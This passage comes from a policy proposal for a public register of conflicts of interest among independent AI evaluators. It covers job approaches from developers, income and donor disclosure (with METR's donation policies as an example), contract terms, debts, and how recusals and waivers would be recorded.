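An evaluator whom a developer approaches about a job should tell her employer and the registrar within a few days, as senior American officials must tell their ethics offices. The public would need to know only if she kept working on the evaluation after the approach. The entry should include her response, so that a developer gains little by making an offer she doesn't want. The registrar could compare her account with the developer's own list of offers to evaluators.

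#### The organisation's income

Everyone at an organisation shares its dependence on a developer, so there is a strong case for publishing the fees, free computing credits and donations from developers' staff that it receives, as shares of its revenue. The main argument against publishing fees is that rivals could undercut them. Publishing ranges instead of exact figures would largely solve this problem.

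Donations from staff at AI companies are easier to misread. AVERI's founder told The Decoder that such donors to his institute "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some of them may well want harsher audits, but a reader cannot tell that from the percentage of funding they provide.

METR's policies show why the register should date every entry. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes a looser rule, under which METR would accept these donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Presumably METR changed its policy. Ana's employer would break the stricter rule but could satisfy the looser one.

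An outside accountant could verify the percentages. Readers could also check total revenue against tax returns. The research nonprofit FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022 to 2024 on a page called *We are committed to transparency*. Returns appear too late to help readers of a new report, but they could later show that an organisation had reported false totals.

#### Large donors and investors

Naming a large donor lets readers look up the donor's other interests, but some donors may suffer reprisals or stop giving if they are named. The register should name outside donors who supply at least 10 per cent of an evaluator's revenue and have a substantial stake in a developer. It should normally group donations from developers' employees by company. It should also name any developer that owns part of an evaluator.

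The evaluator would ask its large donors to declare their stakes in writing. The registrar could compare the answers with public filings, though the filings often omit private investments.

#### Access and contract terms

A reader who knows that the developer could delete findings or had to approve the text can judge what might be missing. Developers may reasonably object that dates and scope can reveal an unreleased model, so the register should publish the dates and a general description of the scope only after the model is released.

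*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who they are. Standard contracts would make this field much shorter, because an entry could state that the standard terms applied and list any exceptions, such as a longer review period. The developer and the evaluator should both confirm the entry, and the registrar should see the contract.

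#### Debts and foreign ties

The register should include any debt an evaluator owes to the developer, such as a loan to buy her shares, because publishing it would help readers. Publishing other debts, or relatives abroad, would mainly help a spy, so these details should go instead to an independent vetting body that tells the registrar only whether the person can take part.

#### Recusals, waivers and missing information

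A blank field could mean that someone has no ties, refused to answer or has an exemption, so the register should use different words for each. It should also show when someone with a conflict received permission to continue, and why. Readers cannot judge that decision if they don't know about it, though evaluators might fairly object that a named waiver marks them as suspect even after an official has found them suitable.

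The register need only show the total number of recusals at each organisation each year. The registrar should compare this total with the sealed declarations. If an organisation reports no recusals for several years although half its staff own shares in developers, it should have to explain how it assigns people to evaluations.
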